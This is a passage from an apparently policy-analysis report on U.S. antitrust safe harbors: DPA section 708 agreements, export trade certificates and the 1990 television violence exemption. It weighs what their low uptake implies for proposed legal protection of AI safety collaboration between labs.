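The agreement ran from August 2020 to August 2025, but GAO reported that FEMA did not hold the first meeting to implement it until October 2020. FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement was well intended but came too late to have a meaningful impact and duplicated other efforts. The officials' criticism is fairly credible because it concerned their own agency's program. The officials attributed part of the delay to the statute's waiting periods, and in November 2024 FEMA asked Congress to make these more flexible in emergencies.

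Companies had begun cooperating before the agreement. In a letter to two senators in May 2020, the medical distributor McKesson (2020) described an informal coalition of large supply companies that had formed early in the crisis and was working with FEMA and the health department. Companies could also get some reassurance more quickly by asking the antitrust agencies, which had promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days. The coalition is evidence that companies could cooperate a good deal without section 708, but its members may still have avoided certain subjects, such as which customers each would supply, because they lacked protection.

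A company that signed the agreement could act under it only after FEMA invited it to join a plan of action and it signed a second commitment. FEMA and the Attorney General could each change or end the agreement, or remove a participant, at any time. Participants paid their own expenses and received no money for taking part.

### What the pandemic committees did

The first meetings on protective equipment were mostly organizational. They aimed to set priorities, choose the first tasks, find gaps in information and identify more companies to invite (FEMA 2020). In autumn 2021, FEMA held half-hour sessions to ask companies about the active plans, for "situational awareness" (FEMA 2021). Such sessions could help officials spot a shortage early, but companies could probably have answered many of the questions without meeting their competitors.

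The transport committee had an even shorter record. It met on March 2, 2022, almost two years after Trump's order, and FEMA then canceled the next six meetings, scheduled through May. FEMA's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* (2022) explains that other efforts were already addressing the committee's draft recommendations and that transport had improved somewhat.

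According to an earlier GAO tally, between March 2020 and September 2021 the government placed 73 priority-rated contracts and orders, supported 60 projects and other actions to expand production, and made one voluntary agreement. The priority ratings sped up the delivery of over 800 million N95 respirators, and the projects raised production capacity by over 50 million respirators a month. The result GAO listed for the voluntary agreement was a plan that helps coordinate the distribution of protective equipment. That is a small result for 18 months in which supplies were often desperately short, though the comparison may understate what the agreement achieved, because coordination is harder to count than respirators.

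The number of companies that signed is unclear. In January 2021 FEMA said that "a wide range" of distributors, manufacturers, industry associations and others had joined, but gave no figure. FEMA's *The Defense Production Act Voluntary Agreement Report to Congress*, which covers 2020, lists the participants in the protective-equipment plan on a single page, so there were probably dozens at most. Others may have signed the general agreement without joining that plan, and more may have joined later.

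### Companies' objections and the gap in the defense

FEMA received 34 public comments on the draft. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance (2020), which represents drug distributors, welcomed FEMA's wish to work with supply-chain experts from industry. AdvaMed, an association of medical-device makers, sent a marked-up version that softened some of the commitments. It changed a statement that the agreement "will" maximize the supply of medical goods to say that it "is intended to" do so, and FEMA's final preface uses the softer wording.

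Section 708 meetings are open to the public by default, and companies also did not want to describe their stocks and suppliers in front of reporters and competitors' customers. In a March 2022 notice, also titled *Meetings to Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708*, FEMA said it was closing the transport meetings because companies might otherwise participate less, and that the agreement's success depended "wholly" on their willingness to take part. To keep companies involved, the agency gave up some of the public's ability to check that competitors were not colluding.

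The defense also may not cover claims under state consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. It applies to suits under federal antitrust law "or any similar law of any State," but plaintiffs often add consumer-protection claims to antitrust suits. If distributors following a FEMA plan sent most of their masks to New York and prices rose in Ohio, Ohio buyers who could not win an antitrust case might sue under their state's consumer law.

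Toto and colleagues argue that the defense should cover such claims when they substitute for an antitrust suit, since otherwise plaintiffs could defeat the statute's purpose by relabeling their complaint. They also suggest that section 708 overrides any state law that interferes with it. In support, they cite a federal judge in Connecticut who criticized drug buyers for piecing together state claims to get around an obstacle in federal antitrust law, but that case concerned payments to delay generic competition, not section 708.

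The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful. Section 708 defines "antitrust laws" to exclude laws on unfair or deceptive practices, so a court would have some difficulty treating a consumer-protection law as a "similar" one. In litigation over generic drug prices, a court has already let antitrust and consumer-protection claims go forward together over the same alleged price fixing. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could extend the defense to consumer claims. A cautious company would want that change before relying on section 708 for anything likely to raise prices.

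### The nuclear fuel consortium

The newest use of section 708 began without a sudden emergency. On May 23, 2025, Trump ordered the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies because the United States did not have enough domestic nuclear fuel to meet expected demand. The Department of Energy announced a consortium in August and held its first meeting on October 23. It published a draft agreement on November 17 and gave the public one week to comment. The Justice Department made its finding on the agreement in December.

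The Energy Department then revised the agreement, and the Justice Department approved the new version on April 17, 2026, almost eleven months after Trump's order. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) describes three committees, each with its own plan of action:

- Material Sufficiency covers mining and milling, the chemical conversion of uranium, and enrichment.
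- Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization covers fuel fabrication, recycling and reactors.
- Human Mobilization covers the workforce, the supply chain, and economics and finance.

The procedure took longer than it had in 2020, but the delay probably mattered less. New fuel plants take years to build anyway, whereas a hospital that needs masks now gets little help from a plan that arrives months later.

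The consortium is also easier to join than the pandemic agreement was. Membership is free and open to any U.S. company in the nuclear fuel cycle, including foreign-owned ones, and to companies that use the fuel. The Office of Nuclear Energy must approve each application. The department's page on the consortium does not give the number of members, and counting the people who registered could overstate it, because one company may register several.

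Legal protection could matter more for the nuclear fuel consortium than it did at FEMA's question sessions. The consortium includes competing fuel suppliers and the reactor owners who buy from them, and one subcommittee deals with economics and finance. If these companies discussed how much fuel reactor owners would buy and on what terms, their lawyers would have good reason to want an antitrust defense.

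The consortium's documented work so far consists of meetings and plans. Neither the Energy Department's page nor the Justice Department's notice reports a shared facility, a joint purchase of fuel or a decision to divide up orders. The revised plans could not take effect until late April 2026, so the lack of joint action is not yet evidence that the consortium has failed.

### Why companies took part

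Companies could have joined these agreements for legal protection, federal money or a say in government policy. Money is the easiest motive to check. The pandemic agreement did not pay participants, and the nuclear consortium is free to join but offers no grant for joining. According to GAO, the Defense Department invested roughly $208 million in health resources between fiscal 2018 and 2024, but under a separate part of the act that did not require companies to sign the agreement.

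Money may still have mattered indirectly. A company that hopes to sell masks or reactor fuel to the government, or to win a subsidy, has reason to stay on good terms with the officials running the program. The exchange is explicit in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, created in 1951, in which airlines commit aircraft for military emergencies and get preference when the Defense Department buys peacetime transport. Neenan and Nicastro discuss the fleet under the act's priority and allocation powers, not as a voluntary agreement, but it shows how the government can persuade transport companies to make such a commitment.

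In every case, firms may have joined to gain a say in policy. Participants in the pandemic agreement could hear what officials expected to need and tell them which orders were unrealistic. The Energy Department says it will work with consortium members to set near-term and long-term goals. A uranium company that doesn't join leaves its competitors to advise the government on the future of the industry.

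The effect of legal protection is hard to isolate because all participants receive it. The timing of applications does not help much. Nuclear companies could apply to join months before the Justice Department approved an agreement, but the protection also covers the talks in which companies and officials develop an agreement, so early applicants may have cared a great deal about it.

Companies' conduct at the meetings is more informative. If they mainly wanted legal protection, they would probably have used it for things they could not safely do without it, such as deciding together who should fill which orders. The pandemic meetings that FEMA described consisted largely of setting priorities, answering questions and drafting recommendations, which better fits a wish for information and influence. But FEMA chose the subjects, so companies may have been ready to do more and not been asked.

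### Why the number of agreements says little about demand

Any two companies with a research project can file under the 1984 research act, but only a federal official can propose a voluntary agreement under section 708. The number of agreements therefore mainly reflects how often officials decided to use the section. Companies might want an agreement and never find a sponsor, or they might sign one they consider a waste of time out of courtesy to an agency that is an important customer.

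Agencies also largely choose how much an agreement covers. FEMA put six plans for different medical needs under one agreement, where another agency might have made six agreements. The Energy Department's revision grouped the phases of the nuclear fuel cycle into three plans without removing any of the main phases. Even experts can miscount agreements, as Neenan and Nicastro did in October 2023 when they described the two shipping agreements as the only ones in existence, although FEMA's agreement had almost two years left to run.

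Companies' responses to an offer would be a better guide to demand than the number of agreements. Officials know which companies they invited, which accepted and which asked to join without an invitation. If 40 of 50 invited companies signed and another 30 asked to be included, that would suggest they wanted something the agreement offered. If only five signed, that would suggest much less interest, even though the number of agreements would be the same.

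Each agreement requires an official judgment about additional cooperation, because the Attorney General must find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved without it. That finding is a forecast by officials who have already decided to support the project. Attorney General William Barr made the finding for the pandemic agreement on July 31, 2020 (Department of Justice 2020), but five years later FEMA officials told auditors that the agreement had duplicated other work. In its April 2026 notice on nuclear fuel, the Justice Department repeated the statutory wording but gave no evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

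## Two narrower laws: export certificates in 1982 and television violence in 1990

Under section 708 only officials can start an agreement, but two narrower laws let companies decide whether to use the protection. From 1983 any American exporter could apply for a certificate protecting its export business from antitrust suits. From December 1990 television companies had three years to write joint guidelines on violence without asking anyone's permission.

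### What an export certificate protects

Congress passed the Export Trading Company Act in October 1982 because it thought American companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, were missing chances to sell abroad. In Japan and Europe, trading companies handled a large share of exports. According to GAO's *Export Promotion* (1986), Congress blamed the missed sales on a lack of expertise, limited financing and government regulation, and thought that easing worries about antitrust law would also help.

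Title III of the U.S. Congress' *Act of October 8, 1982* (1982) lets an exporter ask the Commerce Department for a "certificate of review" covering a specific plan. The exporter must show that the plan will not substantially reduce competition in the United States or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. The plan also must not unreasonably affect American prices, use unfair methods against other exporters, or be likely to lead to the exported goods being resold in the United States. Commerce has 90 days to decide, and the Attorney General must agree.

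A certificate can cover conduct that would be illegal per se in the domestic market. Chlor/Alkali Producers International, a joint venture of four competing makers of caustic soda and chlorine, received one. Each member decided how much to make available for export, but the venture could set export prices and divide foreign customers among the members.

The certificate gives stronger protection than the 1984 research act. No one can bring an ordinary antitrust case, under federal or state law, over conduct that follows the certificate. An injured party can still sue for conduct that fails the statute's standards, but the court must presume that the conduct meets them, and the plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, interest and legal costs. If the court finds that the conduct meets the standards, the plaintiff pays the exporter's legal costs. The Attorney General can also seek a court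 order against conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest."

In return, the exporter gives up some privacy and accepts continuing supervision. Within ten days of an application, Commerce publishes a notice that names the applicant and describes the plan. The applicant supplies information about its market, reports relevant changes and files an annual update. Commerce can revoke the certificate if the conduct no longer meets the standards. Anyone harmed by the decision to grant a certificate has 30 days to challenge that decision in court. By October 1985, a private party had sued the government over the Chlor/Alkali certificate. Soon after the act passed, Abbott, a Justice Department lawyer giving his own views, complained that a law meant to remove regulatory obstacles had added new ones.

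### 57 certificates in two years

Commerce issued its first certificates on October 25, 1983. By October 1, 1985, 57 companies held certificates, which also covered about 230 participating firms and individuals. The number of companies had risen only to 61 by March 1986, when GAO gave the testimony summarized in *Implementation of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1986).

Congress had not forecast how many companies would apply, so the count cannot be compared with a target. The only figure GAO reported from the legislative record was for a different part of the act, which let bank holding companies invest in trading companies. A Senate report projected at most $1 billion in bank investments and loans by October 1987. Two years before that date, the banks' authorized investments came to about $84 million. That figure leaves out loans, but it suggests that the banking part also started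 slowly. Antitrust certificates can hardly explain that slow start, and the same economic conditions may have slowed both parts.

Later writers were also unimpressed. *Export trading companies*, an article in the Journal of Global Marketing, describes "unenthusiastic responses" from small and medium-sized firms, export agents and banks. Waller (1992) titled his law-journal article *The Failure of the Export Trading Company Program*.

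Refusals and poor publicity do not explain the low number of certificates. Commerce had denied no applications by autumn 1985, although it had required changes to some and returned others as incomplete. It had also held dozens of conferences and offered counseling to more than 400 firms.

Some of the certificates covered cooperation that was already under way. According to Commerce, 24 certificates mainly concerned agreements among competitors. These included certificates for seven existing export associations or their members, such as groups that sold cherries, soda ash, catfish and rice. Most of the other certificates covered agreements between a trading company and its suppliers or foreign distributors, such as a promise to sell only through that company. Twenty-nine of the 57 certificate holders were newly organized, so the certificates are more likely to have increased cooperation in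 those cases, but some of these holders might have started without one.

### Whether exporters had much to fear

GAO concluded that antitrust may have been a smaller barrier to exporting than people had thought. Commerce returned incomplete applications to some firms, and most of these firms withdrew them because they had no antitrust issue. They did not handle competing products, or did not want to fix prices or divide markets. The director of a federation representing at least 800 small export companies said that most of its members were specialized and had too little market share to worry about antitrust.

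Title IV of the same act gave exporters another reason not to apply. Under it, the antitrust laws cover export business only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on the American economy or American competitors. Exporters get this protection without applying, much as research ventures get the rule of reason without filing. The Commerce Department thought Title IV might have increased exporting substantially, but no one could measure the effect because companies did not have to report using it.

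The two parts of the law overlap a great deal. Suppose two small American toolmakers agree on the price they will charge in Brazil. If the agreement has no substantial effect in the United States or on other American exporters, antitrust law already doesn't apply to it under Title IV, and a certificate would only confirm this officially. If the agreement does have such an effect, the toolmakers probably cannot get a certificate. Certificates are therefore most useful in doubtful cases, which few small exporters face. For instance, large domestic producers might jointly set the quantities they export, and a court might suspect that this affects supply at home.

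GAO spoke to 23 certificate holders, and 19 said they had antitrust concerns. Such concerns are to be expected among companies that applied for a certificate, so the figure does not show how common they were among exporters in general. Over half of those who responded also mentioned other benefits, such as publicity and credibility, and one company official described the certificate as a Commerce Department "seal of approval." Uptake could therefore include firms that wanted a certificate to impress customers and had never feared a lawsuit.

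These companies described mostly commercial obstacles. Of the 13 that gave a definite answer about their trade volume, only 2 had done as well as they expected. Three blamed the strong dollar for their lack of export business, and five more said it had severely affected them. One bank-owned trading company found on a trip to Europe that good American products cost over a third more than the market price. Other bank-owned companies said American manufacturers either ignored foreign markets or thought they could export without a middleman.

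Overall, GAO thought that foreign economic growth and exchange rates mattered more to exports than the barriers Congress had removed. The evidence suggests that in the first years, legal protection did little to help companies whose products were too expensive to sell abroad. But that period was unusually bad for American exporters, and certificates may have become more useful when the dollar fell.

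### Why broadcasters asked for an exemption

In the mid-1980s, Senator Paul Simon of Illinois turned on a television late at night and saw someone "being sawed in half by a chain saw." According to *The Television Violence Act of 1990* (Schlegel, 1993), Simon asked the industry about violent programs, and its representatives told him that agreeing on voluntary standards would violate antitrust law. In 1986, he introduced the first of several bills to remove that obstacle.

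The networks also had a commercial reason to cut violence only if they did it together. Violence attracted viewers, so a network that cut back alone could lose part of its audience to the others. A joint agreement could prevent this if every network kept to it. The television exemption is an unusually close precedent for an agreed slowdown of AI development because Congress was inviting rivals to hold back something their customers wanted.

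The industry's legal fears had some basis. In 1974, at the urging of the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the networks and their trade association adopted a Family Viewing Policy, which reserved the first hour of prime time for programs suitable for the whole family unless the network broadcast a warning. Television writers and producers sued, alleging Sherman Act violations among other claims, and one production company also sought damages, as Lerner recounts in a law-review article. In a Justice Department case in 1982, a federal court held that one of the trade association's advertising rules was illegal per se. The association's code, which also restricted violence, ended the following year.

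President George H. W. Bush signed Simon's bill on December 1, 1990. The exemption, in section 303c of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, covered joint discussions and agreements limited to "developing and disseminating voluntary guidelines" on television violence. Broadcasters did not have to register, and no official had to attend their meetings. But the exemption did not cover any agreement that resulted in a boycott, and it expired after three years. Because it covered only writing and distributing guidelines, it gave the networks no clear protection if they jointly punished a network that ignored the guidelines. It therefore did little to solve the problem that had made each network reluctant to reduce violence on its own.

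### From joint guidelines to the screen

For two years the industry did not use the exemption. It first met in December 1992, under pressure from Simon, and ABC, CBS and NBC then announced joint standards. The 15 guidelines ruled out glamorous violence, excessive gore and dangerous behavior that children might imitate, and required violence to be relevant to the plot or characters. Schlegel objected that the guidelines did not define violence and that the networks would decide what was "gratuitous" or "excessive." A network could comply without changing much.

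The first obvious test came five months later, in the May 1993 "sweeps," one of the periods when audience measurements help set stations' advertising rates. According to the UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997), the networks' television movies that month included *Ambush in Waco*, *Murder in the Heartland* and *When Love Kills*, and some showed murders in graphic detail. The networks might have ordered some of these films before they adopted the guidelines, but not *Ambush in Waco*, which dramatized a siege that began in February 1993. Violent subjects did not necessarily break such loose guidelines, but there is little sign in the schedule that the networks were holding back when ratings mattered most.

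In June 1993 the four networks, now including Fox, agreed to broadcast warnings before violent programs, which help parents choose but still let the networks show the programs. In August Simon gave the industry 60 days to reduce violence or face action by Congress, and in October Attorney General Janet Reno issued a similar warning, according to Education Week's *Chronology of Television Violence* (1993). The exemption expired on December 1.

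Independent stations adopted their own guidelines in June 1993. Their association reported that all its members and 53 other stations had adopted them or had policies consistent with them, though some stations may have had such policies already. The association also said that stations were moving programs to different times and broadcasting warnings, but it had an interest in satisfying Congress.

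### What the monitors measured

Schlegel wrote that television violence had not noticeably declined by August 1993, but this was an observer's judgment rather than a measurement. An older study, *Violence Profile No. 11*, analyzed 1,674 network dramas shown from 1967 through 1979, but its data end 11 years before the exemption began.

The most detailed figures come from the UCLA center, which began monitoring in the 1994–95 season. The four networks paid about $500,000 a season, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Networks choose UCLA for violence study*. Under the agreement, the networks could not control the findings or read a report before the public did.

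Researchers examined at least four randomly chosen episodes of each regular series in prime time and on Saturday mornings, and every television movie, miniseries and special. They judged each violent scene in context, considering, for example, whether the story needed it, rather than just counting violent acts. They then decided whether the program raised concerns. This method suited the guidelines, which also depended on context, but it made the results depend more on the researchers' judgment.

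Emory University's *Faculty experts respond to UCLA study on television violence* reports that 10 of 121 series raised frequent concerns in the first season, as did about 14 percent of television movies. The Daily Bruin (1996) reported that the number of such series fell in 1995–96. The UCLA center's director credited the networks with responding to its recommendations. The center had met privately with the networks between the two reports and offered suggestions, so its second report partly evaluated the results of its own advice.

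Other observers saw less improvement. On the day the first UCLA report came out, a senator called the new fall schedule "a tragedy," according to the Congressional Record (1995). A three-year study funded by the cable industry found some violence in six out of ten shows. Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (1998) described this as conflicting with UCLA's finding of a steady decline on network television. Both findings could be correct, because a program can contain violence without raising concern under UCLA's method, and the networks could have improved while other channels did not.

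The UCLA results are reasonable evidence that network series improved modestly after 1994. They cannot show what the exemption achieved, because the monitoring began after it expired and there are no 1990 figures based on the same method.

### The exemption and the threat of regulation

Broadcasters acted jointly both with and without an exemption, and the pressure from Washington also varied, which allows a rough comparison of legal protection with political pressure.

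| Period | Exemption | Pressure from Washington | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | No | FCC chairman urges restraint | Family Viewing Policy |
| December 1990 to November 1992 | Yes | Simon encourages voluntary standards | No industry meeting |
| December 1992 to November 1993 | Yes | Hearings, Simon's deadline, Reno's warning | Guidelines and warnings |
| 1994 to 1997 | No | Pending bills, then the V-chip law | Monitoring and common program ratings |

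Joint action followed pressure more closely than it followed the exemption. In early 1994, with nine bills pending, the broadcast and cable networks agreed to pay for independent monitoring, and Simon promised to resist new legislation. Education Week (1994) reported that Showtime's chairman said the monitoring made legislation unnecessary. The UCLA center wrote that its study would probably never have happened without the fear of legislation.

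The V-chip law shows the same pattern. In February 1996 Congress required new television sets above a certain size to contain a chip that could block programs by their rating. It gave the industry a year to create the ratings, after which the FCC could appoint a panel to design them. The industry produced a common system in ten months. When critics complained that the labels gave only a suitable age, most networks agreed to mark sex, violence and coarse language as well, and in exchange key members of Congress promised not to legislate on television content for three years. Only NBC refused, despite the threat of government action.

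Broadcasters created this rating system more than two years after the exemption had lapsed, when they already had some reassurance from the Justice Department. Two weeks before the exemption expired, the independent stations had asked whether they could continue their program, which suggests that legal protection mattered to them. In its *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994), the U.S. Department of Justice said it had no intention of challenging the program. It said the guidelines were voluntary, involved no boycott, and could help competition by giving viewers and advertisers better information. It added that the 1982 advertising case did not prohibit the kind of cooperation Congress wanted to encourage.

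If the department would have given the same answer in 1986, a letter might have achieved much of what the exemption did. But the letter did not bind private plaintiffs, such as the writers and producers who had sued over the Family Viewing Policy. After that lawsuit, the networks might have refused to write joint guidelines in 1992 without an exemption, even under pressure. The exemption may also have made later cooperation easier by getting competitors used to discussing the subject. These possibilities are hard to test with a single industry, especially since Simon was behind both the exemption and much of the pressure.

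Government pressure also created a legal risk. In 1976 a federal district court held that the Family Viewing Policy violated the First Amendment because the networks had adopted it under government pressure rather than independently. An appeals court vacated that ruling in 1979. Schlegel thought that the 1990 act was constitutional but that it raised serious First Amendment questions, and she noted that Simon's 60-day deadline was hard to reconcile with his earlier assurances that the guidelines would be voluntary.

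## Whether low uptake shows that the law was not the main obstacle

Broadcasters left their exemption unused for two years, few exporters applied for certificates, and most research alliances never entered the register. One could argue that antitrust law was therefore not the main obstacle to cooperation among these rivals, because removing the main obstacle would have led to much more cooperation, and little followed when Congress removed the legal risk. This argument bears on current proposals. For instance, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests widening the 1984 research act to cover AI safety.

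Antitrust law could have been the main obstacle to cooperation even if few firms used the safe harbors. An obstacle can be the "main" one in more than one sense, most of the safe-harbor laws removed only part of the legal risk, and low uptake does not mean that little cooperation followed.

### Which projects a safe harbor adds

Suppose a group of rivals is considering a joint project. Let *B* be its benefit to them, *C* its practical cost and *L* its expected legal cost. *C* includes money and staff time, but also the trouble of managing the project and the secrets that partners may learn. The project goes ahead if

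*B* > *C* + *L*.

A safe harbor that removes *L* entirely changes the condition to *B* > *C*, so it adds only the projects for which *B* − *C* is between zero and *L*. Projects with a larger net benefit would have gone ahead anyway, and projects that cost more than they bring in are not worth doing even without the risk of a lawsuit.

Suppose a project carries a 5 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over $20 million in losses. With treble damages, the expected payment is 5 percent of $60 million, or $3 million. Another $1 million in expected lawyers' fees brings *L* to $4 million. A limit to single damages cuts the expected payment to $1 million and *L* to $2 million. A full exemption cuts *L* to roughly zero.

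Now suppose that 100 projects all face this legal cost and differ only in *B* − *C*.

| *B* − *C*, in $ millions | Projects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 40 | Go ahead even without a safe harbor |
| 2 to 4 | 6 | Go ahead with single damages or an exemption |
| 0 to 2 | 4 | Go ahead only with an exemption |
| −2 to 0 | 20 | Fall short by less than $2 million |
| Below −2 | 30 | Fall short by more than $2 million |

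An exemption raises the number of projects from 40 to 50, and single damages raise it to 46. The exemption therefore increases cooperation by a quarter, even though practical obstacles are the main barrier and are enough to stop 50 of the 60 projects that did not go ahead at first. All 60 groups could truthfully tell Congress that they faced a $4 million legal risk, but removing it would change the decision of only ten.

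Public money lowers *C*, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. A $2 million grant for every project adds 6 projects on its own, and an exemption on its own adds 10. Together they add 30, because the 20 projects that just fall short need both. If the law only limits liability to single damages, the grant and the law together add 10 projects, fewer than the 12 from summing their separate effects. So for a venture like SEMATECH, which had both legal protection and a subsidy, it may not be meaningful to attribute a specific share of the result to the law.

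The example gives every project the same legal cost, but large ventures face more legal risk than small ones. According to Sovinsky, the agencies were unlikely to challenge a research venture if at least three independent firms could do comparable research, so two mid-sized companies in a crowded industry had little to fear. A venture that included most of an industry faced more legal risk and was also the hardest kind to run. Stockdale cites a Commerce Department estimate that a large consortium needs at least a year to agree on its research agenda and other management questions. If the projects with the highest *L* also tend to have the highest *C*, legal relief may determine whether a project goes ahead in only a few cases.

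### How the register can mislead

Firms decide whether to register a venture separately from deciding whether to cooperate. They register if the legal costs they expect to save outweigh the drawbacks, which include telling competitors about the project and attracting officials' attention. The same 100 projects could therefore lead to many registrations or only a few.

| Response to the safe harbor | Projects that go ahead | Projects registered | Additional projects |
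|---|---|---|---|
| Confident firms register, hesitant firms do not trust the law | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Hesitant firms go ahead, everyone registers | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Hesitant firms go ahead, almost nobody registers | 50 | 3 | 10 |

The safe harbor achieved nothing in the first case, but a legislator who saw only the register would think it worked far better there than in the third.

The third case is possible only if some protection applies without filing, as the rule of reason does under the 1984 research act, or if company lawyers become less cautious because Congress has approved of joint research. If all the protection depended on filing, the ten hesitant groups would have to file to get it.

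### Cooperation outside the registers

Joint production shows that registrations under the law can fall far short of total cooperation. After Congress extended the 1984 research act to production in 1993, Justice Department data showed only three new production ventures, according to an article later that decade in *Issues in Science and Technology*. *The Welfare Effects of the National Cooperative Research Act (NCRA) of 1984* (Liu, O'Reilly-Allen and Zantout, 2007) covers 342 production ventures that American firms announced from 1979 through 1999, an average of about 16 a year. The two counts cover different years and may define a venture differently, but companies were evidently producing together without registering, so the low number of registrations doesn't show that they had little interest in joint production.

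Companies were also buying more research from each other while they registered fewer ventures. From 1993 to 2003, American companies' spending on research contracted out to other domestic companies grew by 9.4 percent a year after inflation, compared with 4.9 percent for research they paid for and did themselves, according to *Research and Development*. Research contracts usually carry less antitrust risk than joint ventures between rivals but can meet some of the same needs, so the fall in registrations does not mean that companies were relying more on their own laboratories.

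For joint research itself, the most favorable comparison comes from Stockdale, who cites 145 ventures registered in the five years after the 1984 act and 21 formed in the three years before it, or about 29 a year against 7. However, Wright attributes a count of 21 to the National Science Foundation's general counsel and dates those ventures to 1977–79. If both writers mean the same list, the comparison skips the years from 1980 to 1984, when federal policy was already changing. The later figure also includes some ventures that existed before the act, and probably some that one agency's list would have missed, because companies gained a legal benefit by registering. The increase may be real, but these figures cannot show how large it was.

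### The case that practical obstacles dominate

Wright reports that Justice Department officials who supported the 1984 act told Congress that legal uncertainty was inhibiting joint research, but could not name a specific venture that it had stopped. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, testified that the difficulty of managing joint ventures, rather than antitrust law, discouraged businesses from forming them. The lack of examples is only modest evidence that the law was not the main obstacle, since abandoned projects leave few records and companies may not want to discuss them.

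The computer consortium MCC shows that a valuable project could go ahead despite a specific legal threat. In January 1983, before Congress had given MCC any protection, a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer threatened each participating company with an antitrust suit. MCC's founders said that fear of liability had made many companies hesitate to join. The shareholders still invested a total of $600 million. One of them, Control Data, estimated that its $14 million investment would give it access within three years to research costing about $119 million. With a benefit that large, *B* − *C* could exceed almost any plausible legal cost. But by the founders' account, the legal risk did matter to the companies that hesitated, and Wright does not say how many of them stayed out.

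Companies' behavior inside their ventures is better evidence of practical obstacles, because by then they had accepted the legal risk. MCC planned to staff its laboratories with researchers from its members, but according to Stockdale the members sent their less able people. MCC turned away 90 percent of them and hired mostly from outside. In the international venture that developed the V2500 jet engine, each partner built separate components to limit the technology that passed between them, even where this was inefficient. Majewski, in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, found that direct competitors in consortia registered under the 1984 act tended to outsource the joint research, which let them avoid sharing their know-how. A limit on damages does not address a company's fear that its competitors will learn from it.

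Stockdale also describes three consortia, those of the regional telephone companies, the electric utilities and the gas industry, that did a good deal of applied research together. Most consortia kept to basic research or subjects on which their members did not compete. He suggests that the members of these three were willing to go further because they were regulated and did not see themselves as competitors. This supports the view that rivalry is the real obstacle, but companies that hardly compete also have less to fear from antitrust law, so both *C* and *L* were probably low.

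Agreements between companies and federal laboratories offer a cleaner comparison, because the laboratories are not competitors and the agreements therefore raise little antitrust risk. Yet Issues in Science and Technology reports that arguments over intellectual property delayed many of these agreements, even when the company had little interest in patenting the results. If cooperation is this difficult without rivalry, there is no reason to think legal relief alone would make it easy between rivals.

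But some of the practical obstacles may come from antitrust law. A lawyer who worries about a lawsuit may advise engineers to share as little as possible, and an outside observer would see the secrecy but not the legal advice behind it. Even if practical obstacles stop most projects, as in the invented example, legal risk may stop some that would otherwise be worthwhile.

### The case that the relief was too weak to test the claim

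On this view, Congress never removed the legal risk, so the modest response is weak evidence of how much the risk mattered. The 1984 act left companies open to suits, and in the invented example, limiting damages to single damages allowed only six of the ten projects that an exemption would have allowed. Among the other laws, Section 708 required months of approvals, the television exemption did not clearly let networks punish a network that broke an agreement, and small exporters could get certificates mainly for conduct that was already legal.

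New legal protection may also be worth little until courts have applied it. Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures*, points out that lawyers sometimes ignore a change in antitrust doctrine because they prefer familiar tools to untested ones. Courts cannot interpret a new safe harbor until a company uses it and gets sued, and the cautious companies that most need reassurance will wait for others to go first.

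Stockdale argues that the Justice Department's 1980 guide to research ventures may have discouraged the ventures it was meant to encourage, because it opposed industry-wide consortia and called some common contract terms illegal per se. When companies asked for approval of particular projects before 1984, the department sometimes threatened a challenge, demanded burdensome amounts of information or gave no definite answer. Stockdale's view that legal uncertainty may have deterred joint research in the early 1980s is somewhat more credible because he opposed further relief for production ventures.

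Lawyers at the time were also concerned about the burden of claiming relief. According to Wright, the American Bar Association supported freeing research ventures from treble damages but did not want them to have to report to the government first. Congress kept the reporting requirement. If a company's choice of partner would reveal its next product, even a short public notice might hurt the company more than the protection helped it.

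The 2015 cybersecurity act is the hardest case for the view that uptake was low because the relief was too weak. Its exemption was strong, free and automatic, yet information sharing did not visibly fall when it lapsed for six weeks in 2025. Defenders of this view can fairly reply that companies expected Congress to renew the exemption. But if they explain every disappointing result by saying that the relief should have been stronger, no result could count against their view. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how strong a safe harbor must be and how much additional cooperation it should produce.

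### The case that the law worked by reassuring lawyers

Companies do not always weigh legal risk as smoothly as the model assumes. Before the 1984 act, an assistant secretary of commerce, quoted by Wright, told Congress that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties on joint research. MCC's formation shows that this was exaggerated. But if some lawyers did veto any project that a court might judge illegal per se, *L* was in effect unlimited for their clients. A statute that ruled out the per se test could then lead those lawyers to approve a project, even if it barely changed the odds of losing a lawsuit.

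The act could encourage joint research even if firms never filed under it, which is close to what its sponsors said they wanted. Senator Joseph Biden described it as a signal to businesses ready to invest in joint research that antitrust law did not stand in their way. A company's lawyer could read the statute, approve the project and see no reason to file a form that would make the members' names public.

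The many ventures that never registered fit this account. Filing under the 1984 act was cheap, so a company that did not file must have thought that single damages were worth very little to it. The reason could be that joint research had never been legally dangerous, as the practical-obstacles view holds, or that the automatic rule of reason had already dealt with the main danger, as the reassurance view holds. The register would be nearly empty under either view, and the two differ only about how much joint research there would have been without the act.

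The evidence on whether agency guidance reassures firms is mixed. The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats did not satisfy companies, but independent television stations thought even a nonbinding letter was worth requesting.

### The cases compared

The table compares the cases. Its legal risk entries are judgments based on each law's history, since nobody measured *L* directly.

| Case | Strength of relief | Legal risk beforehand | Cost of use | Public money | Government convening | Uptake | Evidence of additional cooperation |
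|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
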